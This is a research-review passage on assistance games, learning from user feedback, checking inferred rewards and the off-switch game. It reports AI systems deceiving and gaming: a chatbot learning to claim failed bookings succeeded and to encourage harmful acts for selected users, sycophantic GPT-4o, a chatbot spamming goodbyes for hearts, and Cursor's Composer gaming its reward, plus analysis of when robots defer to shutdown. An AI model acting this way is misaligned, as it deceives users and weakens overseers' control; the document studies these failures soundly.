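An assistant can learn faster if the person helps it. A person acts pedagogically when they choose actions partly to show what they want, and an assistant is pragmatic when it interprets the person's actions as deliberate hints. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that such cooperation can make an uncorrectable assistant correctable by anyone.

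A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1. The robot initially assigns shape A a probability of 0.2.

An ordinary IRL robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants A must then put their block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to choose the side or the top. If the person chooses the side, Bayes' rule gives

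P(A | side) = 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

If the person chooses the side, the robot's probability for A is still below one half, so the robot adds a block on top and completes B. If the person chooses the top, the robot is certain of B and adds a block at the side. The robot builds B whatever the person does, and this happens whenever its starting probability for A is below one third. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't change this.

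Now suppose the person expects the robot to reason this way but to make occasional mistakes. Someone who wants A does better starting at the side, because this at least makes the robot more likely to add a second side block. Someone who wants B does better starting on top, because this leaves the robot certain that the goal is B. A pragmatic robot that works this out interprets a side block as meaning A and a top block as meaning B, so the person can get either shape. The person loses nothing by signalling this way, because starting B on top is as good as starting it at the side.

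The method depends on how much people adapt. The table shows the average reward if 20% of people want A, calculated for this example.

| | People build as if alone | People anticipate the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2 |

If people build as if they were alone, half of those who want B start at the side, and the pragmatic robot misreads them. It does better on average only if more than half of people anticipate it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

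People may also have too little reason to adapt. If they imagine a Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1, someone who wants B gains 0.44 by starting on top. If they imagine one that rarely makes mistakes, with β = 10, they gain only 0.0025. To choose the top 100 times as often as the side, a Boltzmann-rational person would need a β of their own of about 10 in the first case and about 1,800 in the second. People might instead learn the convention "start on top for B" after a few failures. They would have to learn it only once in a long deployment, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated their example and didn't test it with people.

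The algorithm is fast, taking a number of steps proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. But it works only if signalling does not reduce the reward and every goal has its own signal, which requires at least as many human actions as goals. The Minecraft game does not meet this requirement, since it has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

Hadfield-Menell finds a similar risk when people are still learning what they like. If a person makes choices purely to signal to the assistant, the two can learn as fast as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the assistant interprets the signals differently from how the person meant them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who choose repeatedly among options they don't yet know well. An assistant with the correct model of how they learned reduced regret for most of them. An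 assistant that assumed they already knew the best option and only made random mistakes could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

### Helping without inferring a reward

Some assistants avoid these inferences by not estimating what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, meaning how much their actions affect what happens later. In each state, the measure is the average of

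log [P(future state | state, person's action) / P(future state | state)]

If a traveller presses "cheap" and "fast" equally often and always gets the ticket they asked for, this quantity is log 2, or about 0.69. If the assistant buys the cheap ticket whatever they press, the quantity is zero. The assistant therefore gains by making the buttons work, even if it doesn't know which ticket the traveller prefers.

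The method, called ESR, estimates the two probabilities by training neural networks to match situations with the futures that followed them. One network takes the person's action as an input and another doesn't, and the difference between their scores is the assistant's reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises this reward.

A theorem connects empowerment to the person's own reward. For a Boltzmann-rational person and a long enough horizon,

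average reward ≥ (e/β) × √empowerment

The average covers everything the person might want. The theorem assumes that these rewards are spread evenly over all states and that the person can eventually reach every state. Averaging this way makes sense if nothing is known about the person, but an assistant that knows commuters want to get to work would do better to use that knowledge.

The paper tests ESR in Overcooked, a game about cooking together, with a partner program trained to imitate human players. Higher scores are better.

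| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference assistant scored about the same as random actions in two of them and much worse in the third, so this is weak evidence against reward inference done well. The comparison did not include AssistanceZero, which infers the goal, and no real people played.

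Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer holiday options. The measure counts only the choices people actually make, so it is zero for a traveller who always presses "cheap". An assistant that maximised empowerment could increase it by steering this traveller towards situations where their choices vary more, whether or not the traveller likes them.

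Another reason to change the objective is that constant help can stop people from learning. In an assistance game, both players share one reward function. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is wrong for coaching, because a learner may want to perform well now while the coach should care how well they will perform alone. They built a coach for simulated drone racing that shares the controls and sometimes lets the learner fail. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes with this coach reduced unaided lap times by 28% on average, against 11% and 6% for two other coaching methods. An assistance game could lead to similar behaviour if the learner's own reward function gave enough weight to flying well later without help. But the assistant would have to infer that weight from someone who, during practice,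 is usually glad of the help.

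## What products that learn from user behaviour have shown

Commercial products learn from far more people than any experiment with an assistance game. Few infer a reward function as IRL does, although Google Maps did. Some fit a model that scores outputs by how users are likely to react, which is an explicit but crude estimate of reward. Others directly adjust a policy to produce more of what users responded well to. The signal may be an action, such as a click, or a rating, such as a thumbs-up.

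### What people click and what they say they want

Social media feeds learn mainly from users' actions. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering on it for at least two minutes. It ranked tweets as if engaging with one meant wanting to see it, and didn't infer a reward function behind these actions.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers compared them with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they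 wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
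| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a reader would prefer a random tweet from the algorithm to a random recent one about 52% of the time, and only 45% of the time for political tweets. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore has side effects too. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, and the study didn't measure lasting effects.

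Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how even a platform that only wants to satisfy its users could go wrong. In their model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side, and the time it takes costs W. After each item, the reflective side is still interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user wants to leave, but with probability p the impulsive side moves on to the next item anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. If the user visits at all, then on average

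satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and reduces satisfaction. For example, with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

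A platform that tracks session length sees the same increase, from five items to ten, whether the user's satisfaction has doubled or fallen to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a platform can change only how moreish its content is, meaning how strongly it tempts users to keep going, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero satisfaction. Above that level, the user expects to regret the visit and stops coming.

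Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If so, satisfaction can rise and then fall while sessions keep getting longer, and session length alone doesn't show where satisfaction peaks. Treating session length as a measure of satisfaction is the same kind of misspecification as ignoring a traveller's habit of clicking the top ticket. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how moreish any real platform is.

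### Ratings and flattery in chat assistants

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that ratings, like clicks, can mislead, even though a rating requires the user to make a judgement. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, and for an update to GPT-4o it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

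OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes in a model update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings.

OpenAI's checks failed to stop the GPT‑4o update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Its trials with users normally count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured success by the same signal that the training had rewarded. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term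 satisfaction.

Meta measured a similar trade-off with an explicit reward model. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million replies to predict the probability of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. The team then trained three chatbots, giving this score a different weight in each alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

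| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. People often leave a heart as a conversation ends, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every reply. The reward model predicted hearts very well but was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

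People may also give good ratings to conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude got a higher share of thumbs-up than average when they had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user's judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but it was still above average when the distortion affected the user's beliefs about reality. This may be because people who have come to believe something false see no reason to complain.

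### Manipulating the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot on such ratings, with other language models playing the users. They tuned the chatbot directly on conversations with positive or negative ratings, without a separate reward model.

In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy sessions, some users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users rewarded this, it learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate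 advice.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy sessions, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then tried to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change.

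Carroll and colleagues' theory of influenceable rewards had predicted that systems would influence people when doing so raised the measured reward. These experiments show that a common training method can teach such strategies to a model that has already had safety training. They don't show how often this would happen with real users, because the researchers chose situations they expected to cause trouble and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

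### Learning from what people write next

Most users never rate a reply, but many send another message, which may show whether the reply helped. Several groups have tried to learn from such messages in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT.

Estimates of how much feedback users give depend on what counts as feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages as neutral (82%), negative (17%) or positive (1%). In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted a user's refinement of an earlier request as feedback too. By that definition, about 36% of follow-up messages contained a new attempt with feedback, and fewer than 2% contained praise.

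Automatic labels can also be unreliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Even correctly labelled praise can mislead, because some users praised a chatbot for helping with requests it should have refused.

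A small number of wrong labels can badly distort a reward model. Peng and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on 186,000 replies labelled by how satisfied the user seemed. Some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request, so the team corrected 572 of the resulting labels, about 0.3% of the data. The model trained with these corrections scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90% of the time, compared with 29% without them. It also performed about as well as conventional reward models on several standard tests.

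It also improved when the same amount of data came from more users. This is a concern for a personal assistant, which can't average out one person's unusual reactions against other people's.

Jin and colleagues try to learn individual preferences by summarising each person's past conversations as a short description, such as a liking for statistics, and using it to choose between possible replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses neither ratings nor a separate reward model. A language model can often correct its reply after reading the user's next message, so the method trains it to give the better reply at the start. Both methods improved results on standard tests.

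Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a related approach. They trained Mistral 7B on replies that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to take account of users' complaints. On a test with short questions, it scored 6.3, compared with 5.8 after training on replies that GPT-4o-mini had written without seeing the complaints. On a test with longer and more complex questions, it scored only 31.8 when the training replies took account of complaints, compared with 51.7 when they didn't. One possible reason is that the second test gave clear instructions, which the model followed less closely after learning to guess at unspoken wishes.

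### Coding assistants and accepted suggestions

Coding assistants get faster feedback, mostly from actions. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company tunes the policy directly on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a user accepts with probability p, showing a suggestion earns

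0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the policy should make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The designers chose this reward and didn't infer it from the users. Each new version reaches users and returns fresh data within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code worked or the programmer kept it.

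GitHub found a related problem with its assistant, Copilot. *The road to better completions* says that aiming for a high acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% increase in that number. An early version of its new training method made suggestions longer by adding unnecessary comments, so GitHub introduced a penalty for them.

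Cursor also uses live feedback to train Composer, an agent that can edit files and run commands. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company says it can release a new version of the model every five hours. In a test with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Composer also became 10.3% faster, which might itself have made users happier.

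Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. With the simplified Tab reward, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success would score −0.15 on average, while a discarded example would score 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. At one point, Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

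Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when users are trying to finish real work. That is plausible for mistakes users notice, but if neither Composer nor the programmer detects a security flaw, the edit stays in the code and counts as a success.

### Inferring goals from computer use

Some newer assistants watch everything a person does on a computer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) presents a system that turns screenshots into statements about the user's behaviour, knowledge, beliefs and preferences, each with a level of confidence. For example, it can infer from messages with a friend that someone is preparing for a wedding. The assistant then has an explicit model of the person, but it is written in words, not as a reward function.

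Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to long-term goals in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* Their system, Tempo, groups a person's clicks into actions, actions into activities, and activities into goals. Someone who is using a spreadsheet to work out whether they can afford to move, and texting their partner about schools, may want a stable home for a growing family or may want to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong. Sapkota and colleagues say that more data can't always settle such questions, which is the identifiability problem again. Tempo therefore lets people edit the goals it has inferred and uses their corrections in later inferences.

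Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated the accuracy of the goals it inferred at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. Tempo had asked them about their lives before it began observing, and their answers improved the inferred goals, so the ratings don't show how much it could have learned from observation alone. Sapkota and colleagues also cite evidence that AI descriptions of people can change how those people see themselves. A person might therefore accept a goal partly because Tempo suggested it. The study was too short to show whether the goals would stay accurate over several months.

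*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that learns when to offer help. Coco keeps written notes about the user, but it tunes its policy on whether the user engages with its offers or dismisses them. If it learned only from these reactions, it could avoid rejection by offering less help, and would then get less feedback. Coco therefore also checks its record for signs that it missed a chance to help, such as the user repeating the same operation or getting stuck.

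Ten people tried Coco for a week. Its average F1 score, which is high only if an assistant offers help when people want it and rarely when they don't, rose from 0.20 to 0.52. This large improvement in timing doesn't show whether the help served people's longer-term goals. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that signs of a missed chance to help are not confirmed preferences. Someone who is stuck on a problem may want to solve it alone.

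### Fast feedback on the wrong question

These products quickly learn how to improve the signal they measure. Meta could detect ten extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and Cursor can retrain Composer several times a day. Evidence about what people actually want comes more slowly, and usually from other sources. Milli and colleagues had to survey Twitter users, GitHub listened to developers' complaints, and Meta's researchers read conversations to find out why their chatbot kept saying goodbye.

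Measuring behaviour over a longer period can give a better indication of what people want. Code that a programmer keeps is better evidence than code they accept and then delete. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later, but warn that long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from individual replies. Whether people come back is also only a rough measure of satisfaction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user returns whenever the expected satisfaction is above zero, so a platform that counted returning users couldn't distinguish a satisfaction of 0.1 from one of 10.

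## Checking an inferred reward and deciding when to defer

Nobody can check an inferred reward function directly against the person's actual one, although a company can count heart reactions and accepted edits. An assistant therefore needs indirect evidence that its estimate is good enough to act on, and a rule for when to leave a decision to the person.

### Knowing when it has seen enough

The simplest check, predicting held-out actions, misses any error that doesn't show in behaviour, such as mistaking the commuter's Reward B for Reward A.

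Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this check as a stopping rule for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once its policy matches every held-out action. They also tried stopping once the policy had stayed the same for several demonstrations. That rule was much less accurate, because a run of similar demonstrations leaves the policy unchanged whether or not it is right. For example, a commuter who makes the same trip every morning would satisfy it within a week. Matching held-out actions was more reliable than that rule, but it took more demonstrations than the method they proposed, which bounds the robot's loss.

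The bound comes from Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The system calculates it as follows:

1. It draws many reward functions from its belief.
2. For each one, it works out how much value its policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward function.
3. It sorts the losses and reads off a high percentile, moving up a few places to allow for the limited sample. With 1,000 samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest loss.

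After one cheap purchase, the ticket assistant buys cheap tickets but still gives "time-minded" a probability of 0.27, so the bound on its loss per trip is 1. After ten purchases, seven of them cheap, that probability is below 0.02 and the bound is 0.

In 200 random grid worlds with faultless demonstrations, the bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases. It averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older worst-case bound gave 143 and 48, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. Brown and Niekum also gave their system 100 actions of safe driving and had it rank three policies. It correctly ranked a careful driver first and one that tried to hit other cars last. A simpler method, which compared how often each policy used each lane and hit other cars, ranked the careful driver last because that driver favoured the right-hand lane.

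Trinh and colleagues express the loss as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one, so a person can set a limit such as 30% without knowing the units of the reward. In a study with 11 people, their robot needed demonstrations in about a quarter of the states, compared with 45 to 69% for the other two rules. The participants rated its policies slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. In simulations, a robot that could request a demonstration in the state with the highest bound needed about 13% fewer demonstrations.

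These bounds work well even when behaviour can't show which reward is correct. Suppose the assistant gives Rewards A and B equal probability when the railway reroutes the local train. The local train now has a higher average reward than the direct train, 6.5 against 5, but taking it would lose 3 under Reward A. The bound for the new timetable is therefore 3, a sign that the assistant should ask. If a particle filter had lost Reward A by chance, the bound it produced would be 0.

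### When the human model is wrong

The bound's accuracy depends on the belief used to compute it. Brown and Niekum simulated people who acted at random 20% of the time. The bounds were reliable when the system assumed a β above 1 and up to 10. At β = 50, which treats people as nearly perfect, the bounds were often below the true loss. Trinh and colleagues found that their robot's judgments about whether it had seen enough demonstrations stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The share of cases in which it wrongly declared that it had seen enough rose faster, passing 5% when about 20% were suboptimal.

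Systematic habits are harder for the assistant to handle than random slips. After 100 trips with the traveller who cares about time but often clicks the top ticket, the assistant is almost certain of the wrong reward function, so the bound on its loss is 0, but it actually loses 1 on every trip.

Beliefs are calibrated if those held with 95% confidence are true 95% of the time. Researchers can test this on simulated people, whose reward functions they know, but a real person has a single unknown reward function, so they can't count how often beliefs about it are true. Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage before learning starts, to estimate how reliably the person chooses and set β to match. This would correct a wrong β, but it wouldn't fix a model that leaves out one of the person's habits.

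A candidate reward's probability depends on how well it explains the behaviour compared with the other candidates, so a poor explanation can get a probability near 1 if the others are worse. Checking how well the most probable reward fits the data can expose some of these errors. If the traveller were price-minded, the assistant should have seen about 73 cheap purchases in 100, with a standard deviation of about 4. It saw 60, which is three standard deviations too few. After 1,000 trips, the gap would be about nine standard deviations, so the test gets stronger as the deployment goes on. But it works only because β is fixed. If the assistant could also adjust β, it would settle on 0.41 and predict exactly 60%, so the test would miss the error.

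Adjusting β helps in other cases, such as when a traveller cares only about window seats and ends up with the cheap ticket half the time. After 100 trips, the purchases are about 160,000 times more likely under random choice (β = 0) than under either candidate reward at β = 1, so the assistant can conclude that neither price nor speed explains this person's choices. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac cite a 2018 method in which a robot loses confidence and usually chooses not to act when no candidate goal explains the actions it sees.

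A programming error can defeat a check based on how well a system predicts a person's orders. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers policy mixing, a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues. The system obeys the person for a fixed number of steps, then checks how well its model predicted the orders. If the model did well, the system starts acting on its own inferences. Otherwise it obeys permanently. Carey imagines a system that can't tell two actions apart. For example, booking software might file refundable and non-refundable tickets under one code and always buy the non-refundable kind. The traveller orders refundable tickets a hundred times, and the software predicts every order correctly because it receives only the code. It passes the test and buys non-refundable tickets from then on.

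### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When researchers know the true reward, as in a simulation, they can compare it with the learned one, usually by training a policy on the learned reward and measuring how well it performs under the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can miss errors in the learned reward. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, a system that has learned "A, then C, then B" still chooses A when it is available, but chooses C, the worst option, when it is not.

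Their alternative, called EPIC, compares the rewards directly. It first converts each reward into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The other terms cancel any change that shaping makes to the first. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. A small distance guarantees low regret, even in an environment with different dynamics, if the chosen transitions cover those the resulting policies will produce there.

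*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to data that cover few of the possible transitions.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that use the real dynamics of the environment. These distances also ignore redistribution of reward between an action's possible outcomes, and they underlie the ranking scale that Skalse and Abate used to study wrong human models. The paper proves that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range of possible values, and that EPIC offers no such guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random decision problems,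 a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

Estimates can still be rough. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance to the opposite of the true reward was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the two rewards correctly even though the values were wrong. Each distance also applies to only one environment. For example, rewards A and B are at distance 0 under the commuter's original timetable but at the maximum distance after the railway reroutes the local train.

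The main obstacle to checking the reward an assistant infers for a real user is that there is no true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards with different methods or data and looking for clusters, since a reward that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. This is sensible if the methods make different assumptions, but methods that all ignore the traveller's clicking habit will agree on the same wrong answer.

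### Small errors that optimisation finds

A learned reward can match the true reward almost perfectly on the data and still lead to bad behaviour. Gleave and colleagues built an example called Mirage for a simulated robot that must go round a wall in a maze to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, which it values more than the goal. On an expert's trajectories, the estimated EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which sometimes reached the spot, the distance was 0.40. Robots trained on Mirage earned an average of −30 under the true reward, compared with −5 for robots trained on the true reward.

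Optimising a learned reward can greatly increase its average error. Suppose the reward overrates one unusual connection by 100, and the traveller meets that connection once in 10,000 trips. The average error on the traveller's own trips is 0.01, and another year of watching the traveller would barely change it. But an assistant that chooses the route can pick that connection every day, making the error 100 on every trip. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set can show a reward is accurate only on the test set's own distribution of data, and optimising the reward necessarily changes that distribution.

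In a less artificial example from the same maze, two versions of a standard IRL method each trained a policy and a reward together, and those policies earned −5.4 and −5.1. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the new policies earned −27 and −31. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies such relearning failures in small decision problems and continuous control. If a company running an assistant for years gives it a stronger planner but keeps the old reward, the assistant's good record so far is weak evidence about what it will do next.

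A decent reward can also become dangerous when it is optimised too far. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward often improves performance on the true reward up to a point and then reduces it. The paper also derives a rule for stopping before that point and a training method that maximises worst-case performance over the rewards that might be true. An assistant using either approach would need a well-calibrated estimate of how wrong its reward could be.

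### The off-switch game

Since no test can certify the reward, it helps if the person can stop the system. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot whose goal is to serve a person would let that person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to approve or stop it.

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to buy a non-refundable annual pass for the cheap, slow line. The pass is worth 10 to a price-minded traveller and −20 to a time-minded one, and buying nothing is worth 0. The table shows the expected value of each choice at two levels of confidence that the traveller is price-minded.

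| Choice | 60% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the pass at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a traveller who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Ask a traveller who errs 5% of the time | 5.3 | 9.4 |

A traveller who never errs approves the pass exactly when it is good for them, so asking can't do worse than the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the gain from asking is the smaller of the expected benefit a robot would miss by never acting and the expected harm it would cause by always acting. At 60% confidence these are 6 and 8, so asking gains 6. At 99% they are 9.9 and 0.2, so asking gains only 0.2.

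If the traveller sometimes makes mistakes, the small gain from asking can become a loss. With a 5% error rate, the assistant stops asking when its confidence exceeds 97.4%. If the loss from choosing the wrong pass were 2,000 instead of 20, it would keep asking until its confidence exceeded 99.97%. Ignoring the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car off.

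They also derive the gain for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from asking = σ² × slope − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving the action rises with its value. P(correction) is the chance that the person will overrule the robot's best guess. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and an action with μ = 1, asking gains about 0.2 when σ is 2 and loses about 0.1 when σ is 1. More observation drives σ² towards zero, but the second term doesn't vanish, because a fallible person always has some chance of stopping a good action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

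### Deference in a long deployment

An assistant therefore defers less the longer it watches, even if its inference is wrong. In the ticket example, seven cheap purchases out of ten give a confidence of 98%, so an assistant that expects the traveller to err 5% of the time would already buy the pass without asking. With the time-minded traveller who clicks the top ticket, it would reach that point after roughly 20 trips on average, and the pass would cost that traveller 20.

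Objecting afterwards may not help much. If the assistant assumes vetoes are wrong 5% of the time, each veto divides the odds that the traveller wants the pass by 19. After 100 trips with this traveller, it would take seven vetoes in a row to reverse the assistant's conclusion, and after 1,000 trips it would take almost 70.

A designer could make the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants so that it defers more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They also found that extra deference reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

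Allowing for changes in the person's preferences is a better justified way to keep the assistant uncertain. If it assumes a 5% chance that preferences switch before each trip, its confidence levels off at about 97.0%, just below the 97.4% at which it would stop asking about the pass. It would keep asking throughout its use, although with a smaller assumed chance of change or a more error-prone traveller, it would eventually stop.

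### What a bug does to the off switch

Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes from earlier work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to make a system corrigible. A designer can make the system indifferent to shutdown, make it plan as if shutdown could never happen, or make it uncertain about its reward, as in the off-switch game.

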